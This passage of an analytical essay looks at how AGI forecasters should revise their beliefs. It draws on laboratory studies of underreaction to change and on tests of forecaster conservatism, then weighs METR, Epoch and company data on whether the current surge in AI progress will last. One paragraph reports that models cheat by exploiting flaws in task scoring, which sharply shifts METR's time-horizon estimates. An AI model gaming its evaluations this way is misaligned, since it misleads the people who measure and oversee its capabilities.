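Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the probability task in the journal *eLife* with 30 people in a brain scanner. They used the same urns but lowered the chances of a switch to 1%, 5% and 10%. Their estimates of α and β, like the earlier ones, give the values that people acted on:

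| | Stated value | Value acted on, Massey and Wu | Value acted on, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch | 1% | – | 3.7% |
| | 2% | 3.4% | – |
| | 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| | 20% | 10% | – |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| | 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In the newer experiment, the highest chance of a switch was ten times the lowest, but people acted as if it were less than twice as high. They were closer to ignoring the stated numbers than to using them fully, for both the chance of a switch and the strength of the signals.

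The people who most distorted the chance of a switch were not especially likely to distort the strength of the signals. An AGI forecaster could likewise be good at judging how much evidence a benchmark result provides but poor at judging how often progress changes pace.

### Blending the stated numbers with one's own expectations

In a review published by *eLife*, one reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues objected that many other models would fit the data. Subjects might combine the chance of a switch stated on the screen with their own expectation of what that chance usually is. The average chance across the experiment was about 5%. A subject who gives 30% weight to the stated chance and 70% to an expectation of 5% would act as if the chances were 3.8%, 5.0% and 6.5%, almost exactly the estimates in the table.

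This reading makes the subjects look more reasonable. Someone who doubts a stated number or hasn't fully taken it in has reason to lean on what is typical, just as a student who doubted Edwards's experimenter had reason to discount his chips. The reviewer also raised the less flattering possibilities that some subjects ignored the numbers altogether, shifted their answers towards 50%, or gave too little weight to extreme probabilities.

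Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had dealt with such concerns by using medians, matching the correct answers across settings, and asking for predictions as well as probabilities. They added that they aimed to study a psychologically motivated hypothesis, not to compare every possible model. The matched answers are evidence against a bias towards 50%, since they were all near 50% already. But they don't rule out blending, because a subject who pulls every stated number towards the average will still overrate the chance of a switch in stable, noisy systems and underrate it in unstable, precise ones.

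The reviewer suggested comparing experiments with different averages, which the published estimates roughly allow. People acted on a stated chance of 10% as if it were 6.5% when the experiment's average was 5.3%, 7.1% when it was 9.3%, and 8.0% when it was 10%. Blending predicts such a rise, but the differences are small and the experiments also differed in other ways.

*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) ran a stronger test by showing each person only one system, so that the others couldn't influence her. It divided 240 people among the 12 systems from the first experiment. System neglect was weaker but didn't disappear. In the first four sequences, people with 60-40 urns had a β of 1.03, almost exactly right, compared with 1.78 when students moved between systems. People with 75-25 or 90-10 urns still gave each ball too little weight. Blending with the other systems may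 therefore explain much of the excessive weight on weak signals, but it can't explain why people who saw only one system underweighted strong signals, unless they brought a low expectation with them from outside the experiment.

### Learning how changeable the world is

In other experiments, people have to learn the chance of a change from experience. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. The better option stayed the same in one phase and kept switching in another. People's learning rate, or gain, was higher when it kept switching, as it should be.

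In *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating in a Changing Environment*, Nassar and colleagues (2010) asked people to predict the next number in a noisy series whose average sometimes jumped. After a jump, people moved their predictions a long way towards the latest number, then moved them less as the series settled down.

So people do respond to how changeable their surroundings are. This is compatible with system neglect, because people can raise their gain when change becomes more common and still raise it by too little. They may also learn more from experience than from a percentage on a screen, but the tasks differ in too many ways to show this.

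Li and colleagues tested whether practice helps when people know the odds. Each person judged 20 sequences from the same system and found out after each one when the switch had happened. Between the first four sequences and the last four, average earnings rose from 84.2% to 86.6% of what a Bayesian would have earned. Most of the improvement came from people with precise signals, who learned to give them more weight, and from people in the least stable systems, whose estimates came closer to the true chance of a switch. But they were still underreacting at the end.

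People improved less in systems where a red ball often followed the first blue one. How often this happened accounted for 40% of the variation in learning between systems, though this figure is rough because there were only 12 systems. A blue ball followed by a red one looks like a false alarm, whether or not a switch has occurred.

### A rare change, with weak or strong signals

The estimates from Wang and colleagues can be used to predict how someone watching for a rare change would judge its probability. Suppose the chance of a switch is 1% before each draw and every ball so far has been blue. The table compares the correct probability of a switch with the probability that a person who fits the average estimates would give.

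| Blue balls in a row | Weak signals (60-40): correct | Weak signals: average subject | Strong signals (90-10): correct | Strong signals: average subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 48% | 38% |
| 3 | 7% | 36% | 89% | 71% |
| 4 | 11% | 55% | 99% | 90% |

When the signals are weak, she overreacts from the start. After four balls, she thinks a switch is more likely than not, though its probability is only 11%. When the signals are strong, she suspects a change slightly too early and then accepts it too slowly. Earlier experiments also found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters share this bias, slow revision during a surge is a sign of it only if the evidence was strong, and forecasters often disagree about whether it was.

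The subjects knew that there were only two urns and that a switch was permanent, so they had to detect a change but didn't have to judge whether it would last. The experiments therefore don't measure how well an AGI forecaster would judge whether a surge will continue.

Nobody gives an AGI forecaster the chance of a regime change or the reliability of a benchmark. Massey and Wu acknowledge that people usually lack these numbers, and they leave open how people estimate them. Participants in the laboratory lose money by relying on their own expectations because the correct numbers are available. An AGI forecaster has to rely on her own expectations, and so does an observer who thinks she is overreacting or underreacting.

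## Tests that separate the two explanations

An observer who sees only a forecaster's published revisions can't tell how strong she thought the evidence was. In logarithms, the exponent rule that Edwards fitted to his students is

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio)

The published forecasts give only the left side of the equation, which in the surge example is the same for the Bayesian and her conservative twin, whose c is 0.5. Watching more fast quarters doesn't help tell the two apart, because each one gives the same equation.

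The problem extends beyond this example. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if nothing restricts what people might believe about an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, even behaviour that looks stubborn. To find c, an observer has to learn the forecaster's likelihood ratio, either by asking her or by using evidence whose strength she has already agreed on.

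### Asking for forecasts in advance

The observer can ask the forecaster how likely the surge is to continue through the next quarter, and what she would believe in each case. Both forecasters would say 34.9% if it continues and zero if it ends. The Bayesian gives an 86% chance that it continues, so her expected later belief is 30%, the same as today. The twin gives only a 74.8% chance, so her expected later belief is 26%.

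A gap of four points is hard to see if forecasters round to the nearest 5%, so it is better to ask about a whole year. The Bayesian gives the surge a 59% chance of lasting four more quarters and would then forecast 51%, which again averages to 30%. The twin would also forecast 51%, but gives the surge only a 42% chance of lasting that long, so her average is 21%. Asking about much longer periods narrows the gap again (her average over eight quarters is 23%), because a surge that survives for years is almost certainly a lasting one on either forecaster's assumptions.

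The twin fails this test because she is as conservative about imagined evidence as about real evidence. Another conservative forecaster might correctly work out in advance that one more fast quarter should raise her forecast to 40%, then raise it only to 35% when that quarter comes. Her advance answers would be coherent, so the observer has to record them and compare them with her later forecasts.

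People can also revise well but predict their revisions badly. In an online experiment reported in *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt compared the beliefs people hold after seeing a signal with the beliefs they say they would hold if they saw it. For a Bayesian, the two should be equivalent. They found significant departures from Bayes' rule when people reasoned about signals they hadn't received, partly because hypothetical signals seemed less informative. People also had more trouble when the possible signals were asymmetric, as they are in a surge, where another fast quarter is weak evidence and the end of the surge is conclusive. A forecaster who revises perfectly in practice might therefore say that a fast quarter would take her to only 32%, and look almost as incoherent as the twin.

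The table shows what four forecasters would say about the next quarter and what they would do if the surge continued. All four start with a belief of 30% and know that it will fall to zero if the surge ends.

| Forecaster | Chance the surge continues | Belief she expects if it does | Average of expected beliefs | Actual belief if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 86% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
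| Conservative about imagined and real evidence | 75% | 35% | 26% | 35% |
| Conservative about real evidence only | 75% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Bayesian who underrates imagined evidence | 86% | 32% | 28% | 35% |

The last column is the same for everyone, so published forecasts are not enough to tell the four apart. The observer can do so with the other columns if there is no other news during the quarter. In practice there will be other news, and a forecaster who falls short of her recorded figure can say that it was bad. The observer can reduce this problem by asking her, as soon as the quarter ends, what she would believe if she had learned only that the surge continued.

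### Conditional forecasts that already exist

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) what events would change their minds about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then forecast some of these events and estimated the chance of extinction if each one happened.

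McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find informative questions, not to test for conservatism, and their survey let a conservative forecaster through. It checked that

P(extinction) > P(extinction | event) × P(event)

Anyone who breaks this rule has assigned a higher probability to extinction together with the event than to extinction alone. But the twin passes the equivalent check about the surge, since 30% is more than 26%. The observer can detect her mistake only by also asking what she would believe if the surge ended. She would say zero, but if he instead calculates that figure from her other answers, he will get about 15% and she will seem coherent.

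The survey also prompted people to revise incoherent answers, and the researchers followed up with those who didn't. This is reasonable if the goal is usable forecasts, but it removes evidence of the forecasters' mistakes, so a test for conservatism would have to keep the first answers. Those answers may be unreliable, because many participants initially struggled to give logically coherent conditional forecasts, and McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for such forecasts.

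The choice of event also matters, because if a forecaster expects an event to barely change her mind, conservatism will barely change her answers. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about extinction each question was expected to resolve. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from their interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems would, by 2030, keep a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely or using their money, but the superforecasters expected the answer to resolve only 3.6% of the uncertainty.

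McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts starting in 2030, as the questions resolve, and comparing them with the recorded ones. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides more material for this comparison. People sceptical of the danger typically said theoretical arguments didn't persuade them, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. If those demonstrations occur and the sceptics don't revise their forecasts, they can't easily claim the evidence was weak.

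Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the institute's indicator questions to the public, along with forecasts of extinction conditional on each one. The forecasting platform combines the answers of whoever takes part, so if the combined figures don't average correctly, one reason could be that different people answered different questions.

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 for decades, so it is hard to reward careful answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. This could undermine a test of conservatism, because a forecaster who is paid for guessing what others think has a reason to report their view of how long bursts of progress last instead of her own, which is what the observer needs to know.

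All these exercises concern extinction rather than whether a surge will last. Researchers could use the same method to test AGI forecasters, asking, for example, whether a named capability index will still be rising at the faster rate in a year. The answer would be known much sooner than 2030.

### News that points the other way

After eight fast quarters, both forecasters put the probability of a lasting regime at 72%. Suppose an audit then finds that AI companies have been drawing on a stockpile of unused chips, which has now run out. Both forecasters agreed beforehand that such a report would be 20 times more likely if the surge were a burst. The Bayesian divides her odds by 20, so her probability falls to 11% and her mean date moves from 2039.2 to 2048.3. The twin divides hers by the square root of 20, about 4.5, so her probability falls only to 36%, with a mean date of 2044.5.

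During the surge, the twin's belief that bursts end quickly made up for her conservatism. That belief has no bearing on the audit, so her forecast and the Bayesian's now differ. The test wouldn't work if the contrary news were just a slow quarter, because the twin can hold beliefs about slow quarters that keep her forecasts identical to the Bayesian's, as the earlier example showed.

The observer has to ask the forecaster how likely the report is, rather than how likely the reported fact is, because the report could be wrong. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that auditors would correctly report an exhausted stockpile if the surge were a burst, and a 2% chance if it weren't. The ratio is 20. If she also thinks there is a 9% chance that they would mistakenly report one in either case, the probabilities of the report become 49% and 11%. The ratio drops to about 4.5, and Bayes' rule takes her to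 36%, which is where the twin stops. Corner and colleagues raised the same problem about Edwards's experiments.

People also tend to underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence, so a forecaster who is conservative about a ratio of 20 might not be conservative about an ordinary fast quarter. Weaker news would be a fairer comparison, but the two forecasts would then be hard to tell apart. If the report had a ratio of 1.25, the Bayesian would go to 67% and the twin to 70%.

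A forecaster could also resist contrary news because she gives too much weight to what she already believes. Augenblick and Rabin treat this as a separate bias with its own exponent, which can be written as

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

An a above 1 means that a person exaggerates her existing belief whenever she updates it, which Augenblick and Rabin call confirmation bias. News that agrees with her can distinguish this bias from conservatism. Contrary news alone can't, because both make her move too little. In one of their examples, a person gives a hypothesis a 20% chance and then receives news that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false. Under Bayes' rule she should move to 6%. With a c of 0.5 she would stop at 11%, and with an a of 2 she would fall to 1.5%. An observer should therefore try both kinds of news and conclude that she is conservative if she moves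 too little both times.

### More reliable measurements

Better measurements can also distinguish the two forecasters who estimate an underlying rate of progress. Both have a gain of 0.27. The unbiased one thinks permanent changes have a tenth of the variance of the noise, while the conservative one thinks the two variances are equal but makes only 44% of the revision she should.

If a new version of the capability index averaged ten times as many independent tests, the variance of its noise would fall to a tenth. The unbiased forecaster's gain should then rise from 0.27 to 0.62. The conservative forecaster should have a gain of 0.92, but she makes only 44% of each warranted revision, so her actual gain would rise only to 0.40. If the next measurement were 10 points above their forecasts, the unbiased forecaster would move 6.2 points and the conservative one 4.0. Even with perfect measurements,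 the conservative forecaster would close only 44% of the gap, while the unbiased one would close all of it.

Both forecasters revise faster when the measurements improve, so faster revision doesn't prove learning. The observer has to know how much faster a learner would revise. Even that may not help if the conservative follows Edwards's exponent rule instead of making a fixed share of each revision. For example, two independent reports, each as informative as one fast quarter, multiply both the Bayesian's odds and the twin's odds by 1.25 twice.

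The forecasters must also agree on how much the measurements have improved. Running more tests reduces random noise, but the index may still be a poor guide to what a forecaster cares about if AI companies have trained their models to do well on that kind of test. She could then have good reason to leave her gain unchanged. People also respond too little to differences in reliability even when they know the exact numbers, as Massey and Wu's subjects did, so a gain that hardly changes might reflect this error instead of a general reluctance to revise.

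If the forecaster is learning, her gain should also rise as measurements confirm the new rate. Several years at that rate make permanent changes look more common, so a forecaster who was unsure how common they are should give each new measurement more weight. But the increase is small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and she thinks it equally likely that permanent changes have the same variance as the noise or a tenth of it. The rate jumps from 10 to 20 and stays there. After three yearly measurements, her probability for the higher variance has risen from 50% to 69%, and her average gain should have risen from 0.44 to 0.51. With a gap of 5 points left, that increases her revision by about a third of a point.

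### Questions that resolve soon

If a forecaster is conservative by habit, she probably underreacts to new evidence on other subjects too. The observer can give her many short-term questions about elections, prices or wars, and check whether her revisions were too small once the outcomes are known. If she revises slowly only because she doubts that the AI surge will last, her revisions on these questions should be about the right size.

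This test assumes that people carry their habits from one question to another, and there is some evidence that they do. Augenblick and Rabin studied geopolitical forecasts and calculated how much each person's forecasts moved beyond what her gains in certainty could justify. This excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with the excess in the second half. Many people made very few forecasts, which makes their figures unreliable. Among those who made more than the average number, the correlation was 0.71.

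But about 64% of these people revised their forecasts too much. Perhaps this was partly because the organizers encouraged them to update and paid them for taking part rather than for accuracy. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume by default that regular forecasters are conservative.

Short-term questions about AI are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A forecaster who thinks the surge in AI progress may end at any time will set her forecast of next quarter's top benchmark score between the fast and slow outcomes. While the surge lasts, her forecasts will keep being too low, much as traders' forecasts of the peso were before it fell. Her errors will look like underreaction on dozens of questions, but those questions all depend on the same surge. Short-term questions on other subjects avoid this problem, though nobody knows how well a habit measured over a few months predicts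 how someone will revise a forecast about the 2040s.

### Belief movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a test that doesn't require the likelihood ratio. It relies on the fact that when a Bayesian changes her mind, she must on average become more certain.

For each revision, from a probability p to a new probability p′, they define

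movement = (p′ − p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the old value minus the new one. Subtracting this from the movement gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

When the forecaster revises, 2p − 1 is fixed. By conservation of expected evidence, p′ equals p on average, so the right side averages zero. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence is.

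In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

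Conservative people's beliefs move too little. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who each saw 20 fairly strong signals and then learned the truth. For those with a c of 0.75, beliefs moved only 73% as much as they should have, given how much uncertainty fell. For those with a c of 0.85, it was 84%.

When the forecaster goes from 30% to 72% in eight fast quarters, the squares of her eight revisions add up to 0.022. Her uncertainty falls by only 0.008, from 0.210 to 0.202, because 72% is only slightly farther from 50% than 30% is. She has moved nearly three times as much as she should have, which would suggest overreaction, but the Bayesian and her conservative twin both follow this exact path.

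The Bayesian's forecast moves too little when the surge continues because the large revision happens only if the surge ends. At the start, her forecast has an 86% chance of rising 4.9 points and a 14% chance of falling 30 points to zero. Her expected movement, measured in squared changes, is 0.86 × 0.0024 + 0.14 × 0.09 = 0.0147, which equals her expected reduction in uncertainty. But a record that covers only a continuing surge contains none of the falls, so one such record can't separate the two explanations.

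With records of many surges, the observer could check whether the forecasts fit the world, but he still couldn't tell the Bayesian from her conservative twin. If bursts really end with 36% probability each quarter, as the twin believes, the expected movement in the first quarter is 0.024 and the expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.040. The twin fails the test, as a conservative should. The Bayesian makes the same forecasts, so she fails too, although her only mistake is about how long bursts last.

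A computer program's forecasts can also move too little. Augenblick and Rabin examined the baseball website FanGraphs, whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% too little. The algorithm relied on results from similar situations over roughly the previous ten years, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed since. An AGI forecaster who judges a new surge by old ones could revise too little for the same reason, without being conservative.

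The test can be adapted to dates if the forecaster gives her uncertainty along with her mean. The expected squared movement of the mean must equal the expected fall in the variance. A series of median dates without ranges isn't enough to run the test.

Random reporting error is another problem because it adds movement and could therefore hide a good deal of conservatism. If a forecaster's stated probability typically differs from her real belief by 2 percentage points, the error adds 0.0008 to the expected movement of each revision, while the average movement per revision in the eight-quarter path is only 0.0027.

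### How much a short record can show

Augenblick and Rabin also simulated how often their test would detect a conservative forecaster with a c of 0.85. It detected her 13% of the time with 10 independent forecast histories of 100 signals each, 25% with 30 histories, and 63% with 100. A test for correlation between successive revisions detected her only 14% of the time, even with 100 histories. That is not much better than chance, since both tests wrongly flag a perfect Bayesian about 5% of the time.

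As a rule of thumb, they recommend using their test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A forecaster who starts at 30% and follows a question until she is certain should move 0.21 on average, so she would need to watch about 15 surges to the end. Eight quarters of one surge provide less than 1% of the required movement. Adding more forecasters who watch the same surge wouldn't solve this problem.

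Nordhaus's correlation test has a similar problem. If successive revisions are unrelated, the correlation measured from n of them has a standard error of about 1/√n. With twelve quarterly revisions, the standard error is about 0.29, so the measured correlation would have to exceed about 0.57 before an analyst could confidently rule out chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 revisions, or 25 years of quarterly forecasts.

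Even a correlation above 0.57 could mislead the analyst. In the surge example, the Bayesian has a 35% chance of seeing twelve fast quarters in a row. Her twelve revisions would then all point the same way and be similar in size, which gives a correlation close to 1 on Nordhaus's assumption that revisions average zero. The analyst would conclude that she was biased, because the standard error formula doesn't allow for a rare, large reversal that hasn't happened yet. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 histories, the simplest correlation test wrongly rejected perfect Bayesians 67% of the time. A version that allowed for revisions of varying size mostly avoided this error.

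The regression of forecast errors on revisions can't give a fair result until the data include deadlines by which AGI did arrive. Questions with early deadlines, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of next year, can be scored sooner, but they all resolve "no" as long as AGI hasn't arrived. Anyone who raised her probability for one of those deadlines will appear to have overreacted, however good her reasons were.

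Contrary news produces the largest gap between the Bayesian and her twin of any test in the table, 25 points after a single report. The observer can't choose when such news will arrive, but he can ask for conditional forecasts at any time.

| Test | What the observer needs | A Bayesian who is learning | A conservative | Where the test can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average her conditional forecasts | Her chance that the surge continues, and her belief in either case | Average equals today's 30% | Average is 26% for one quarter, 21% for a year | Imagined evidence seems weak; prompts to revise hide the error |
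| Compare them with later revisions | Recorded answers and a later forecast | Moves as far as she said | May stop short of what she said | Other news arrives; she may have predicted her own conservatism |
| Give her contrary news | A report whose strength she agreed on beforehand | Falls from 72% to 11% | Falls from 72% to 36% | Doubts about the report; confirmation bias |
| Improve the measurements | An agreed reduction in noise | Gain rises from 0.27 to 0.62 | Gain rises from 0.27 to 0.40 | Less noise doesn't make a benchmark relevant; may miss the exponent rule |
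| Ask short questions on other subjects | Many questions with known answers | Revises correctly | Revises too little | Habits may not carry over to long-range forecasts |
| Compare movement with uncertainty | Probabilities from about 15 or more independent surges | Equal on average, if her beliefs about surges are right | Too little movement, unless her errors cancel | Can't separate twins who make the same forecasts |

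## What AI progress data say about whether the surge will last

A forecaster watching the current surge has to judge whether AI progress has sped up, whether the measurements are sound, and whether the faster rate will last. About a year of good data can reveal a speed-up, but learning whether it will last takes longer. In the earlier example, the forecaster's AGI date should be nearer 2035 if the faster rate lasts and nearer 2050 if it doesn't.

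### How much faster AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%.

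According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days among models released since 2024. The horizon rose from less than four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The 196-day average includes the fast years, so doubling took longer than that before 2024.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held but not increased.

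The index and METR's 80% time horizon agree fairly well. Ramez Naam, a critic of fast-progress forecasts, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen about five points with each doubling of the horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon would therefore double every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling every seven or eight months.

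A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

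This second speed-up depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos in early 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with its rivals. While a company is catching up, it improves faster than the frontier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

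The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If both keep growing at those rates, the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total.

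### How soon a speed-up becomes visible

In six months, a horizon that doubles every 89 days goes through 2.1 doublings and one that doubles every 196 days goes through 0.9, a difference of 1.1. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about two doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. If two models have independent errors of this size, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.7. The gap between the two growth rates therefore amounts to 1.5 standard errors after six months and 3 after a year, so a speed-up of this size should be fairly clear within a year.

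The measurements have become less precise as models approach the limit of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of 0.9 doublings. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimated horizon of about five hours, so the estimate rose by 1.3 doublings. A forecaster would have expected a rise of 0.4 doublings at the old rate and 0.9 at the new rate. The observed rise is consistent with either rate, because the comparison has a standard error of about 1 doubling.

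METR's David Rein wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Timothy B. Lee quoted him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. METR later warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of estimates, that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

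### Whether the measurements are sound

Many criticisms of METR's measure concern the length of the horizons. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear goals and automatic scoring. If these problems made every horizon ten times too long, the doubling time would still be correct. An error makes progress look faster or slower than it is only if the error grows or shrinks as models improve.

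The choice of tasks can change the measured rate of progress. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, but the doubling time fell by nearly a fifth mainly because the tasks changed. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates of how long the others take. If those estimates are too high, the newest models look better than they are.

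In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, lowering Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, roughly a quarter of a doubling. The change is small compared with the model's confidence interval and equals less than a month of progress at the faster rate.

A much larger problem is that models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it measured in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The choice of scoring rule could therefore hide a slowdown or make progress look like a surge.

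Other benchmarks have faults that can distort a trend in either direction. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified during training, which makes progress look faster than it is. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84%, and scores would level off near there even while models kept improving.

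In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

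Leading models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2024, when horizons rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 40 minutes for o1. The surge also seems to begin then, so some of the early speed-up may be an artefact. But progress remained fast afterward. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 100 days. If that count is off by one doubling in either direction, the doubling time would be between 75 and 135 days, still shorter than the long-run doubling time.

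We can say that AI is improving twice as fast as before only if we have a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI has such a scale. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days is rising at a steady rate if we count doublings, but accelerating if we count hours. A forecaster needs to know which scale better reflects how much work remains before AGI, and she can't learn that from the charts.

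### Benchmarks and research inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses the company's own records to estimate how often its AI agents succeed at real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so by October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

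Naam finds much slower progress at the same company. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Converting capability scores into time horizons gives lengths 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

A rough calculation shows that these findings are compatible. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The agents improved faster on tasks they usually failed than they became dependable. This calculation extends each curve well beyond the data, but it suggests that a forecaster's view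 of the surge could depend on how much reliability she thinks AGI requires.

AI's judgment may also lag behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI depends on such abilities, a lasting surge in coding might not bring it much closer.

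### Reasons to expect a temporary burst

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from gains that companies can make only once. One source of these gains is reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

Reasoning training was cheap to expand at first because it was a tiny part of the total cost of training a model. Suppose a company spends $99 million on ordinary training and $1 million on reasoning training. Spending ten times as much on reasoning training adds only $9 million to the total. A second tenfold increase adds $90 million, and a third adds $900 million, bringing the total to about $1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, progress should slow once reasoning training accounts for most of the cost.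 Inference compute has a similar limit, since at some point it becomes cheaper to pay a person to do the same work.

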